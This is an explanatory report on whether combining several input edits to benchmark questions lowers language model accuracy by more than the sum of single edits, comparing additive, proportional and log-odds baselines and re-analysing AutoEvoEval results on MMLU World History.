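# Compounding perturbations: do several input edits together lower language model accuracy more than the sum of single edits?

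## What does it mean for stacked edits to do more damage than their sum?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which also lets it answer questions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including world history and professional medicine. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

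Benchmark questions are mostly clean text. Working systems usually receive text with typing errors or characters misread by scanning software, according to *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026). To measure the effect of these flaws, researchers deliberately alter benchmark questions and test accuracy again. An input edit, or perturbation, is any change to the text of a test question or prompt, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an added answer option.

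A short question about octopuses can serve as an example. Its misspelling comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), and its answer options are invented.

| Version | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How many hearts does an octopus have? | (A) one (B) two (C) three (D) eight |
| Typo | How many heartts does an octopus have? | (A) one (B) two (C) three (D) eight |
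| Added wrong option | How many hearts does an octopus have? | (A) one (B) two (C) three (D) eight (E) nine |
| Both edits | How many heartts does an octopus have? | (A) one (B) two (C) three (D) eight (E) nine |

The right answer is C in all four versions, and a person who knows it would hardly notice the changes. An edit is answer-preserving if the question still has a known right answer afterwards, even if the answer key has to change. For instance, shuffling the options moves "three" to another letter. One of the 22 edits that *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) applies to multiple-choice questions replaces the right option with "None of the above", which then becomes the right choice. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an edit must not change the expected answer or remove information that the question needs.

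### Chains of edits

A chain of edits applies each edit to the output of the previous one. Wu and Liu call each step a round, meaning a round of editing the question, not a turn in a conversation.

The order can matter, because the second edit works on a text that the first has already changed. In an example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space yields "HelloWorld", but deleting the space first leaves only one word to capitalise and yields "Helloworld". Similarly, if the option "nine" is added to the octopus question before a shuffle, it can end up anywhere in the list, but if it is added afterwards, it is always last. Romanou and colleagues found that the order of two edits could change a model's accuracy substantially. The damage done by two edits therefore needs to be measured separately for each order.

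### Why most tests make one edit at a time

Researchers began by testing single edits. In 2018 Belinkov and Bisk showed that misspellings and scrambled letters broke machine translation systems, and over the next two years Ebrahimi, Jin and their respective colleagues built attacks that searched for the small changes most harmful to a model. Moradi and Samwald then tested four then-current language models on 14 kinds of everyday noise, one kind at a time. The large test suites have mostly used the same method.

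One reason to test edits one at a time is that if accuracy falls, there is only one change to blame. Another is the number of runs that combinations require. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TESTNAV* that four kinds of edit at six levels of severity each (counting "no edit" as a level) make 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations, and each one means running the model on the whole test set again. Tools are also designed around single edits. The library that Tran describes, released by IBM in 2026, offers 68 edits and applies exactly one per call. To chain edits, a user has to feed the output of one call into the next, and the catalogue allows more than 4,400 ordered pairs.

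### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose we test a model on four versions of a benchmark: the original, one with only edit A, one with only edit B, and one with both. We need a few definitions to describe stacking in terms of the four accuracies.

- The **single-edit drop** is the accuracy on the original questions minus the accuracy after one edit.
- The **combined drop** is the accuracy on the original questions minus the accuracy after all the edits together.
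- The **interaction** is the combined drop minus the sum of the single-edit drops.

All three are in percentage points. A fall in accuracy from 80 to 72 percent is a drop of 8 points but also a loss of 10 percent of the right answers, and papers do not always distinguish the two. Wu and Liu, for example, put a percent sign on differences in points. If the interaction is positive, the edits together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, and the effect is superadditive. The effect is subadditive if the interaction is negative, meaning the edits together lower accuracy by less than that sum, and additive if the interaction is zero.

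With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that often pass for one another.

The weakest standard is that the combination is worse than either edit alone. Two unrelated harmful edits will usually meet it, since each does some damage of its own. Pharmacologists, who face the same problem with drug mixtures, call this comparison "highest single agent". In their review, *Analysis of drug combinations*, Foucquier and Guedj (2015) accept it as proof that a mixture works better than any of its ingredients alone, but as very limited evidence of synergy, the pharmacologists' word for a superadditive effect.

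A stronger claim is that the two edits together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops. This is superadditivity as defined above, and it is the literal meaning of "more than the sum of its parts."

The remaining claim uses a different comparison, the proportional baseline, which is the accuracy we would expect if each edit removed a fixed fraction of the remaining correct answers, regardless of other edits. An edit that removes a tenth of the correct answers on clean questions would also remove a tenth of those that survive another edit. The second edit has fewer correct answers to remove, so the proportional baseline predicts a slightly smaller loss than the sum does.

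Ecologists, who study how warming, pollution and other stresses combine, have written all three down as formulas. With C for the accuracy on clean questions, and A and B for the accuracies after each edit alone, the versions in Morris, Loewen and colleagues (2022), in *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems*, become:

- stronger edit alone: the lower of A and B
- sum of the drops: A + B − C
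- proportional baseline: A × B / C

Each formula predicts the accuracy after both edits, and each claim is that the observed accuracy fell below that prediction. As long as both edits do harm, the stronger edit alone always gives the highest prediction and the sum always gives the lowest. A result below the sum's prediction is therefore below the other two as well, but a result below one of those two may not be below the sum's.

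Papers on language models often mix these claims. Wu and Liu write that combining two edits "amplifies" the damage, and in the same passage that the total is "often greater than the sum of their individual effects". The first statement could be true even if the second is false. Romanou and colleagues describe losses from pairs of edits as "far exceeding the effect of individual perturbations". That is only the weakest of the claims, however large the losses are.

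In ecology, the share of studies found to show synergy depends partly on how synergy is defined. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* (Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei, 2015) compares two reviews, one that found synergy in more than half of its studies and one that found it in only a third. The reviews covered different experiments, but Piggott and colleagues think most of the gap comes from the reviews' different definitions of synergy. They also took a published set of 170 studies and reclassified the same studies under a different rule, and the share counted as synergistic fell from 36 to 31 percent.

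That rule concerned pairs in which one stress harms and the other helps. Edits can form such pairs too, because some raise accuracy. Suppose one edit lowers accuracy by 8 points and another raises it by 3, so the sum predicts a drop of 5. If the observed drop is 7, the interaction is +2 and the effect is superadditive, yet the model does better with both edits than with the harmful one alone. In such mixed pairs, the claims can no longer be ordered from weak to strong, so a paper has to report the single-edit drops as well as whether the effect is superadditive.

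### An invented example

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80 percent on clean questions, 72 percent after edit A and 70 percent after edit B. The single-edit drops are 8 and 10 points, so simple addition predicts a drop of 18 points after both edits, to 62 percent. For the proportional baseline, edit A leaves 72/80, or 90 percent, of the original accuracy, and edit B leaves 70/80, or 87.5 percent. Together they should leave 0.9 × 0.875 = 78.75 percent of the original accuracy, which gives an accuracy of 63 percent.

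The two predictions differ by one point here. In general, the gap is the product of the two drops divided by the clean accuracy (8 × 10 / 80 = 1), so it matters only when the drops are large. Three possible outcomes compare with the predictions as follows.

| Accuracy after both edits | Combined drop | Interaction | Against the stronger edit alone (70) | Against the proportional baseline (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
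| 66 | 14 | −4 (subadditive) | 4 lower | 3 higher |
| 62 | 18 | 0 (additive) | 8 lower | 1 lower |
| 55 | 25 | +7 (superadditive) | 15 lower | 8 lower |

If accuracy fell to 66, a paper could truthfully report that stacking edits makes things worse, but the edits would overlap, lowering accuracy by less than the sum of their separate drops. At 62, the effects add exactly. That is one point below the proportional baseline, but one point is one question in a hundred, so it would take a large test to tell 62 from 63. Only 55 supports the claim that stacked edits do more damage than their sum, and it does so on all three yardsticks.

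Suppose a model gets 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right, and assume for now that edits only spoil right answers and never repair wrong ones. Edit A alone spoils 8 answers and edit B alone spoils 10. If the 8 are all among the 10, the pair spoils 10 and accuracy is 70. If the two sets don't overlap, the pair spoils 18 and accuracy is 62. If the questions spoiled by one edit are no more or less likely to be spoiled by the other, about one question belongs to both sets by chance, and accuracy is 63. Research on animal deaths from multiple stresses interprets the formulas in the same way. According to *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, the multiplicative formula implies that sensitivities to the two stresses are uncorrelated, and the formula that counts only the stronger stress implies a strong positive correlation.

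An accuracy of 55 falls below this range. The two edits together spoil 25 answers, but the single edits can account for at most 18. The model must therefore have answered at least 7 questions correctly under each edit alone and incorrectly under both together. Any superadditive result requires such questions. They would most likely be ones where the model had a small margin, meaning that before any edit it only weakly preferred the right answer to the best alternative.

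Real edits do correct some wrong answers, so the net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed. Tran reports that swapping in easily confused words left net accuracy almost unchanged on every model, although about fifty answers changed on each. The four accuracies are enough to calculate an interaction, but identifying the questions that produced it requires results for each question.

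Published interactions often have the opposite sign from the one used here, so comparing them requires checking each paper's formula. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, subtract the combined drop from the sum of the single drops. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, subtract the accuracy that addition predicts from the accuracy they observe. Both formulas would turn the example's +7 into −7, so a negative number means superadditive damage in both papers. Liu and colleagues mostly use fractions instead of percentages, so they would report −0.07.

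### What hangs on the answer

Inputs from real users often carry several flaws at once. Liu and colleagues note that people who write to a model in English as a second language may use unusual grammar and also make typing errors, while most studies have looked at the two separately. Jadhav and colleagues make a similar point about commercial software, where a single prompt may demand a certain output format, assign the model a role and stress that the task is urgent.

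If the effects of edits add, ten edits need only ten tests, and anyone can use existing single-edit results to estimate the damage from any combination by adding up the drops. If they do not add, the estimate will be wrong, and as Jadhav and colleagues argue, a reliability claim based on single tests may not carry over to the prompts that real systems send. The error can go either way, since the sum would make a model look more fragile than it is if the effects were subadditive. This is also why this report mainly compares joint damage with the plain sum and uses the proportional baseline as a check. Piggott and colleagues recommend the additive model for testing whether single effects can predict a joint one.

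The interaction also affects which flaws are worth repairing. Suppose edit A in the example is spelling mistakes, and a spell-checker could remove them all before the text reaches the model. Judging by the single-edit test, the spell-checker would add 8 points of accuracy. For inputs with both flaws, it would raise accuracy to 70, a gain of 15 points if accuracy starts at 55 but only 4 if it starts at 66.

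## Why can the same loss count as more or less than the sum?

The same loss of confidence can lower accuracy by different amounts, depending on how accurate the model already is. An edit that makes a model slightly less confident in every answer will lower accuracy by only a few points if the model gets nearly everything right, because it is confident enough in most answers that they stay correct, but may lower it by many points if the model gets half the questions right. Two such edits together can therefore lower accuracy by more or less than the sum of their separate drops, even if neither changes how much the other reduces the model's confidence.

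Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre car journey. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so whether the starting speed "interacts" with the increase depends on whether we measure speed or time.

### The same two edits from different starting points

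We can start with the log-odds, a scale on which the effects of the edits add. If p is the probability of a right answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50 percent and has no upper or lower limit, so another edit can always move it further.

Suppose each of two edits lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1, whether or not the other edit is made. Each edit then divides the odds by about 2.72. From a starting probability of 95 percent, the odds fall from 19 to 6.99 (87.5 percent) after one edit and to 2.57 (72.0 percent) after both. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points, assuming that every question on the benchmark starts with the same probability of a right answer.

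| Clean accuracy | After one edit | After both | Sum of drops | Combined drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0 | 97.3 | 93.1 | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| 95.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 | +8.0 |
| 80.0 | 59.5 | 35.1 | 40.9 | 44.9 | +4.0 |
| 73.1 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 0 |
| 50.0 | 26.9 | 11.9 | 46.2 | 38.1 | −8.1 |

The edits don't interact in this imaginary model, yet their combined effect is superadditive when clean accuracy is 95 percent and subadditive when it is 50 percent. The effect is exactly additive at 73.1 percent, where the clean accuracy and the accuracy after both edits average 50 percent. For any two harmful edits that add on the log-odds scale, the effect is superadditive if these two accuracies average more than 50 percent and subadditive if they average less. A model that improved from 50 to 95 percent would therefore begin to show "compounding" damage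 even if each edit still shifted its log-odds by the same amount.

Experiments have to determine whether the effects of real edits add on this scale. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found that the effects of many small wording choices roughly add.

Economists ran into the same problem with logit regression, a standard method that treats the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a sum of effects. Researchers who suspect an interaction add a term for it and look at its coefficient. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that this coefficient is not the interaction in the probabilities. For two yes-or-no factors, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, calculate the latter as:

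P(both) − P(first only) − P(second only) + P(neither)

When the factors are edits, this quantity is the interaction used here with its sign reversed. It can differ from zero even when the coefficient is exactly zero, as in the table. Ai and Norton found 72 articles with such terms in 13 economics journals, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

Norton and colleagues also warn that the sign of the interaction can vary between observations. This can happen within a single benchmark, because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. If half the questions start at 95 percent accuracy and half at 50, overall accuracy goes from 72.5 to 57.2 after one edit and 42.0 after both. The interaction is +8 points on the easy half and −8 on the hard half. These nearly cancel, so the overall interaction is about −0.1 and the losses appear simply to add. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit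 Regressions*, sympathises with the econometrician Greene, who thought such averages nearly meaningless and suggested plotting every value instead.

### Which questions are about to fail?

The argument can also be made from the margins of single questions. A question's margin is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the best wrong answer before any edit. Suppose edit A lowers every margin by a, edit B lowers every margin by b, and the two reductions add. The model then fails a question when the total reduction exceeds its margin.

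So the drop from edit A is the share of questions with margins between 0 and a, the drop from edit B is the share between 0 and b, and the combined drop is the share between 0 and a + b. If b is the larger push, subtraction gives:

interaction = (share of margins between b and a + b) − (share of margins between 0 and a)

The model answers questions with margins between b and a + b correctly after either edit alone but not after both, so the sum of the single-edit drops leaves them out. It answers questions with margins between 0 and a incorrectly after either edit alone, so the sum counts them twice. The combined drop is larger than the sum when more questions are left out than are counted twice.

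In the following example, two models answer the same ten questions. Edit A lowers the margin on each question by 1 and edit B by 1.5, so together they lower it by 2.5. A negative starting margin means the model was wrong before any edit.

| Question | Margin, model X | Result, model X | Margin, model Y | Result, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | wrong already | −1.2 | wrong already |
| 2 | −0.3 | wrong already | −0.3 | wrong already |
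| 3 | 0.6 | fails under A or B | 0.3 | fails under A or B |
| 4 | 1.7 | fails only under both | 0.6 | fails under A or B |
| 5 | 1.9 | fails only under both | 0.8 | fails under A or B |
| 6 | 2.1 | fails only under both | 1.2 | fails under B |
| 7 | 2.3 | fails only under both | 2.2 | fails only under both |
| 8 | 2.8 | survives | 3.1 | survives |
| 9 | 3.5 | survives | 3.5 | survives |
| 10 | 4.0 | survives | 4.0 | survives |

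With both edits applied, each model's accuracy falls from 80 percent to 30, a drop of 50 points. In model X, each edit alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the sum is 20 and the interaction is +30. In model Y, edit A alone lowers it by 30 points and edit B by 40, so the sum is 70 and the interaction is −20. Model Y already missed most of its weak questions under single edits, so the pair could add few new errors. Model X had only one question weak enough to miss under a single edit, but several others that it missed only under both.

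Starting accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether the combined loss exceeds the sum. The log-odds table covers the special case in which the margins follow a logistic distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve. At 95 percent accuracy, the cutoff between right and wrong lies in the tail of the curve, and each edit moves it towards the middle, where more questions lie. At 50 percent, the cutoff starts at the peak and each edit moves it away. Real edits also lower some margins more than others and may even raise some, which the ten-question example leaves out.

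*Predicting the synergy of multiple stress effects* (Liess, Foit and colleagues, 2016) presents an ecological model of almost the same form, the Stress Addition Model. In it, each animal dies when its total stress exceeds its capacity, and the capacities follow a bell curve. *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* gives an example with one stress that kills 30 percent of a population and another that kills 11 percent. Addition predicts that the two together kill 41 percent, while the Stress Addition Model predicts 78 percent. Across 250,000 simulated cases, the Stress Addition Model never predicted fewer deaths than addition, because every animal starts out alive and hardly any have a capacity near zero, as in model X. A benchmark can be more like model Y, because the cutoff may already fall where many questions are clustered.

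*Ensemble epistasis* describes the counterpart in biochemistry, called "threshold epistasis". A mutation that has no effect on a very stable protein can ruin a less stable one. The effects of several mutations are additive in energy but not in the protein's activity.

### Floors and ceilings

On multiple-choice questions, the practical floor is usually the accuracy of guessing, which is 25 percent with four options. A model at 70 percent then has about 45 points to lose. If two edits each lower accuracy by 25 points, their sum is 50, and the combined result will be subadditive almost regardless of what the edits do to the model. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, make the same point about animal populations, which cannot fall below zero. When addition predicts an impossible value, a smaller loss is no evidence that the stresses interact.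 This floor may explain Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, where edits that lowered accuracy by 20.6 and 19.1 points separately lowered it by only 26.9 together. They call this saturation.

A partial remedy is to count only the accuracy above chance. In the example with two drops of 25, the model starts 45 points above chance, and each edit alone leaves 20 of those points. If each edit removes a fixed fraction of the accuracy above chance, the two together leave 20 × 20 / 45 = 8.9 points, for an accuracy of 33.9 percent. Adding the two drops gives a predicted accuracy of 20 percent, which is below chance.

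The accuracy floor is not quite fixed. Adding a fifth answer option lowers chance accuracy to 20 percent, and an edit that draws the model towards one particular wrong answer can push accuracy below chance.

When accuracy starts near 100 percent, single edits can seem harmless. From 99 percent, each edit in the log-odds table lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, or three to four questions on a test of 200, which is easy to mistake for noise. The two edits together lower it by 5.9 points, and anyone who had recorded the single drops as zero would think the whole loss came from combining them.

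Testing models only at middling accuracy doesn't solve this, because the curve bends there too. In the log-odds table, a model that falls from 80 to 35 percent stays far from 0 and 100, and the interaction is still +4. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as only the visible part of a more general problem with scales.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists have known about the general problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment on forgetting in which recall fell faster under one condition than under another. Recall is only an indirect measure of what is stored in memory, so a faster fall in recall does not necessarily mean that memories decay faster. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the probability of recalling it. Two of the curves preserved the difference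 in decay, one eliminated it, and one reversed it.

Loftus showed that if we know only that the measure always rises with the underlying quantity, we can trust only crossover interactions, where a factor's effect changes direction depending on the other factor. Wagenmakers and colleagues call all other interactions removable, because some rescaling of the measure turns them into plain addition. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) explain in *Buy three but get only two* that these interactions are ambiguous because two effects that simply add can produce the same pattern if the measure is not a straight-line function of the underlying quantity.

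If two edits are each harmful alone and their joint effect is superadditive, accuracy must be lower after both than after either one. Each edit therefore does harm with or without the other. Because there is no crossover, every superadditive result from two harmful edits is removable, meaning that some rescaling of accuracy makes the effects additive. Such a result can still reflect a real interaction, because the rescaling needed may be far-fetched, and a scale that works for one pair of edits should also fit other pairs on the same model. But the four accuracies alone can't prove that the edits interact inside the model.

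If one edit is harmful and the other is helpful on its own, their combined loss can exceed the sum on every scale that rises with accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 80 percent on clean questions, 72 after edit A, 83 after edit B and 68 after both. Edit B raises accuracy by 3 points on clean questions but lowers it by 4 once edit A is in place, and changing to another such scale cannot turn a gain into a loss.

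Loftus describes another test, called double cancellation, for factors with at least three levels each. Imagine rewording questions not at all, lightly or heavily, and adding no typos, a few or many. Suppose that:

- accuracy with no rewording and few typos is higher than with light rewording and no typos
- accuracy with light rewording and many typos is higher than with heavy rewording and few typos

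If the effects add on any scale, we can add these two inequalities. Light rewording and few typos appear on both sides and cancel, so accuracy must be higher with no rewording and many typos than with heavy rewording and no typos. In one of Loftus's numerical examples, the first two comparisons hold (70 against 65 percent, and 45 against 35) but the third fails (50 against 55). No rescaling can remove that interaction, even though it is not a crossover interaction.

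### What each baseline asks

The earlier invented example, with accuracies of 80 percent (C), 72 (A) and 70 (B), shows how the log-odds baseline compares with the other two.

| Baseline | Formula | Predicted accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of drops | A + B − C | 62 | Can we add up single-edit results to forecast the loss? |
| Proportional | A × B / C | 63 | Do the two edits spoil the same questions only as often as chance would have it? |
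| Log-odds | odds(A) × odds(B) / odds(C), turned back into a percentage | 60 | Does one edit change how far the other shifts the model's preference? |

The log-odds method can predict a lower accuracy than the sum does, as it does here. An observed accuracy of 61 percent would mean a superadditive loss by the usual definition, but it would be slightly above the log-odds prediction. The 55 percent in the earlier example is below both predictions.

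The proportional baseline gives different answers depending on whether we multiply accuracies or error rates, a problem Pimentel and colleagues point out for survival and death. In the example, the error rates are 20, 28 and 30 percent, so multiplying them gives 28 × 30 / 20 = 42 percent errors, or an accuracy of 58 percent instead of 63. Pimentel and colleagues show that only multiplying survival rates fits the idea of unrelated sensitivities, which for a benchmark means multiplying accuracies. The sum and the log-odds baseline give the same result with either accuracies or error rates.

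The log-odds baseline applies to single questions, so it can mislead when it is computed from overall accuracy. On the benchmark that was half easy and half hard, the effects of the edits add exactly in log-odds on every question. But if we convert the overall accuracies to log-odds, one edit lowers the result by 0.68 and both edits together lower it by 1.29, which is less than the 1.36 expected from doubling the single-edit drop. A careful test would use the model's probabilities for each question.

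Pharmacologists also use a check called a sham experiment, in which they combine a drug with itself. The two edits in the log-odds table have identical effects, so they could be the same edit applied twice, such as five typos and then five more. By the plain sum, typos would then be superadditive with themselves when accuracy starts at 95 percent. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) discusses the Loewe additivity model alongside the proportional model, which pharmacologists call Bliss independence. The Loewe model avoids this problem by predicting that a drug combined with itself works like a double dose. Applying it to edits would require measuring accuracy at many strengths of each edit.

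The two drug models can disagree so much that a pair of drugs is synergistic under one and antagonistic under the other. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers agreed, as a compromise, that authors may use either model as long as they name it. Tang and colleagues think this left too much freedom, since researchers tend to choose the model that predicts the weaker joint effect, which makes synergy easier to find. Researchers can also switch baselines by accident. Pimentel and colleagues cite a review of marine studies in which about a third of the studies analysed logarithms, which tests the proportional baseline, but discussed the results as if they had tested the sum.

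More data will not settle which scale to use. In *The Problem with Interactions*, Grossmann (2025) works through a table of success rates in which "no interaction" means a success rate of 50 percent under addition, 40 percent under the proportional model and about 53 percent under log-odds. With a large enough sample, a result that shows no interaction on one of these scales will show a significant interaction on the others.

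### Users see accuracy, not log-odds

One can fairly object that people who use a model see right or wrong answers, not log-odds, and that a loss of 23 points is just as real even if a curve can explain it. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* quotes the sociologist Trent Mize, who takes a similar position on yes-or-no outcomes in general and treats the predicted probabilities as the metric of interest.

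Simonsohn says the answer depends on the research question. He calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the bend of the curve and "conceptual" if one factor really changes the effect of another. His example is a school that texts parents when a student misses homework. If we want to know how likely the student is to get an A, the ceiling on grades should count, because top students would get an A anyway. If we want to know whether the texts make students more involved, grades are only a proxy, and the ceiling hides changes in involvement.

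A company deciding whether to clean up its users' text is in the first situation, so it should compare the combined loss in accuracy with the plain sum of the losses from single edits.

An interaction measured in accuracy depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as on the edits, so it can give wrong predictions when applied elsewhere. In the log-odds table, the pair lowers accuracy by 8 points more than the sum of the single edits for the model at 95 percent. Adding the same 8 points to the sum for the model at 50 percent predicts a drop of 54 points, but the actual drop is 38. A fall of 1 in log-odds per edit predicts both results correctly. A claim that typos make a model more vulnerable to rewording needs evidence on the scale of log-odds or margins, because accuracy can show the same pattern when typos have no such effect.

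## How far does accuracy fall along a chain of edits?

AutoEvoEval (Wu and Liu, June 2025) reports results for whole chains of edits as well as for each edit alone, so we can compare the accuracy lost to a chain with the sum of the losses from its individual edits. Wu and Liu tested eight models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, GLM-4, Mistral-small, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) on four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, world history, professional psychology and professional medicine). The newest model, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later ones.

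### The edits one at a time

Six of the 22 edits follow simple rules, such as shuffling the options. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the other 16 from instructions and examples. A single edit lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on average, but the effects varied widely. The table shows the drop in accuracy for some of the edits, averaged over models and subjects. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Edit | Single-edit drop |
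|---|---|
| Reverse the logic of the question | 43.8 |
| Replace the right option with "None of the above" | 30.7 |
| Rewrite the options using retrieved background text | 17.9 |
| Turn the question into true/false judgements | 14.2 |
| Put the options before the question | 13.4 |
| Insert stray characters | 11.1 |
| Add plausible wrong options | 4.7 |
| Add irrelevant options | 3.8 |
| Reword the question | 1.3 |
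| Add supporting information to the options | −9.3 |
| Add irrelevant information to the options | −9.4 |

Without the two most harmful edits, the average drop is only 4.3 points.

The scoring rule may explain much of the largest drop. Reversing a question that asks which option is true usually makes three of the four options right. Wu and Liu give 0.3 of a point for naming only some of the right answers, so a model that always named only one right answer would score 30 percent. On reversed World History questions, five of the eight models scored between 26 and 30 percent. Newer models also tend to stop early. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on logic questions that could have several right answers. In 58 percent of responses, the model stopped after one or two right options, although it had identified more in its reasoning.

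The two edits at the bottom of the table probably give away answers. Adding supposedly irrelevant information to the options raised Mistral-small's accuracy in mathematics from 24 to 61 percent. Wu and Liu suspect that the helpful additions contain unintended clues.

### Pairs of edits

Judging by their clean accuracies, the pair and chain experiments cover only World History. That subject has 237 questions, according to *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test that used the same four subjects, so one question is worth about 0.42 percentage points of each model's accuracy.

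Wu and Liu tested five pairs of edits and wrote that applying both edits often lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from each edit alone. Their averages support this for two of the five pairs.

| Pair | Sum of drops | Combined drop | Interaction | Models above the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options, then shuffled order | 6.8 | 9.5 | +2.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Irrelevant options, then shuffled labels | 7.9 | 8.6 | +0.7 | 4 of 8 |
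| Irrelevant options twice | 7.9 | 6.8 | −1.1 | 6 of 8 |
| Plausible wrong options, then irrelevant ones | 11.4 | 8.6 | −2.8 | 2 of 8 |
| Plausible wrong options twice | 15.0 | 7.9 | −7.1 | 0 of 8 |

Every pair of edits lowers average accuracy by more than its stronger edit alone, which is the weakest of the three claims. Across the 40 combinations of model and pair, the drop in accuracy is larger than the sum of the single-edit drops in 18, smaller in 21 and equal in one. The three pairs whose average drop is smaller than the sum also have a smaller drop than the proportional baseline.

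Shuffling might make irrelevant options more harmful because it scatters them among the original four. Without a shuffle, they come at the end of the list, where a model can easily ignore them. The effect is clearest in Mistral-small. Shuffling raised its accuracy by 3.4 points on the original questions but lowered it by 5.9 points once the irrelevant options were added. Measuring accuracy on a different scale cannot remove this interaction, because the effect of shuffling changes sign. But the gain was eight questions and the loss fourteen, so chance in the shuffling could explain much of the reversal. Without Mistral-small, the average interaction for this pair of edits falls from 2.7 to 1.7 points.

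The effects of adding plausible wrong options seem to overlap. A model that still answers correctly with one batch added will often do so with a second, and three of the eight models scored higher with two batches than with one. The shape of the accuracy scale can't explain this overlap, because adding the average effects in log-odds instead predicts a drop of about 16 points from two batches, twice the observed 7.9.

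Adding irrelevant options twice makes six models lose four to seven more questions each than the sum of their single-edit losses. But Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3.1-8B lose so much less than their sums that the average loss is also below the sum. Wu and Liu conclude that models with lower clean accuracy are more vulnerable to combined edits, and name Llama-3.1-8B as the worst affected. However, Gemini 1.5, which had a clean accuracy of 81.9 percent, lost an average of 16.5 points over the five pairs of edits, compared with 13.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

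A larger experiment found that the effects of edits were nearly additive. *MMLU-SR* (2024) replaces key terms with invented words and supplies their definitions, in the question, the answers or both. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the whole of MMLU fell by 6.1 points with edited questions, 11.6 with edited answers and 18.6 with both, which is 0.9 points more than the sum of the separate drops. Romanou and colleagues came closest to replicating the pair experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and found that some pairs of edits compounded while others counteracted each other.

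### Five rule-based edits in a row

Wu and Liu also built three longer chains. The most damaging one consists of five edits that follow fixed rules. Applied to the octopus question, it could go like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | How many hearts does an octopus have? (A) one (B) two (C) three (D) eight |
| 1. Random labels | How many hearts does an octopus have? (E) one (U) two (M) three (V) eight |
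| 2. Shuffled order | How many hearts does an octopus have? (V) eight (E) one (M) three (U) two |
| 3. Stray characters | How m#any hea%rts does an oct$opus have? (V) ei%ght (E) o#ne (M) th$ree (U) t%wo |
| 4. "None of the above" | How m#any hea%rts does an oct$opus have? (V) ei%ght (E) o#ne (M) None of the above (U) t%wo |
| 5. Options first | (V) ei%ght (E) o#ne (M) None of the above (U) t%wo How m#any hea%rts does an oct$opus have? |

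The right answer is now M. A person who knows that octopuses have three hearts could still find it, with some effort.

This chain lowered average accuracy by 52.9 points, from 76.2 to 23.3 percent. The single-edit drops in the World History appendix add up to 45.6 points, so the interaction is +7.4 points. The proportional baseline, computed from the averages, predicts a drop of only 36.7 points. The models differ so much that the average describes none of them well, so the table below gives the comparison for each model. Its second-to-last column adds the effects in log-odds. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

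| Model | Clean accuracy | Sum of drops | Combined drop | Interaction | Drop predicted by log-odds | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 | 19.0 | 6.8 | −12.2 | 22.3 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5 | 24.1 | 45.1 | +21.1 | 39.3 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.9 | 57.0 | 71.3 | +14.3 | 64.3 | 10.5 |
| GLM-4 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 68.4 | +14.3 | 60.6 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.7 | 48.1 | 68.8 | +20.7 | 55.3 | 13.9 |
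| GPT-4 | 83.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | +9.7 | 64.8 | 14.8 |
| Mistral-small | 75.1 | 43.9 | 70.9 | +27.0 | 46.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 59.9 | 23.9 | −36.0 | 28.6 | 5.6 |
| Average | 76.2 | 45.6 | 52.9 | +7.4 | 47.6 | 23.3 |

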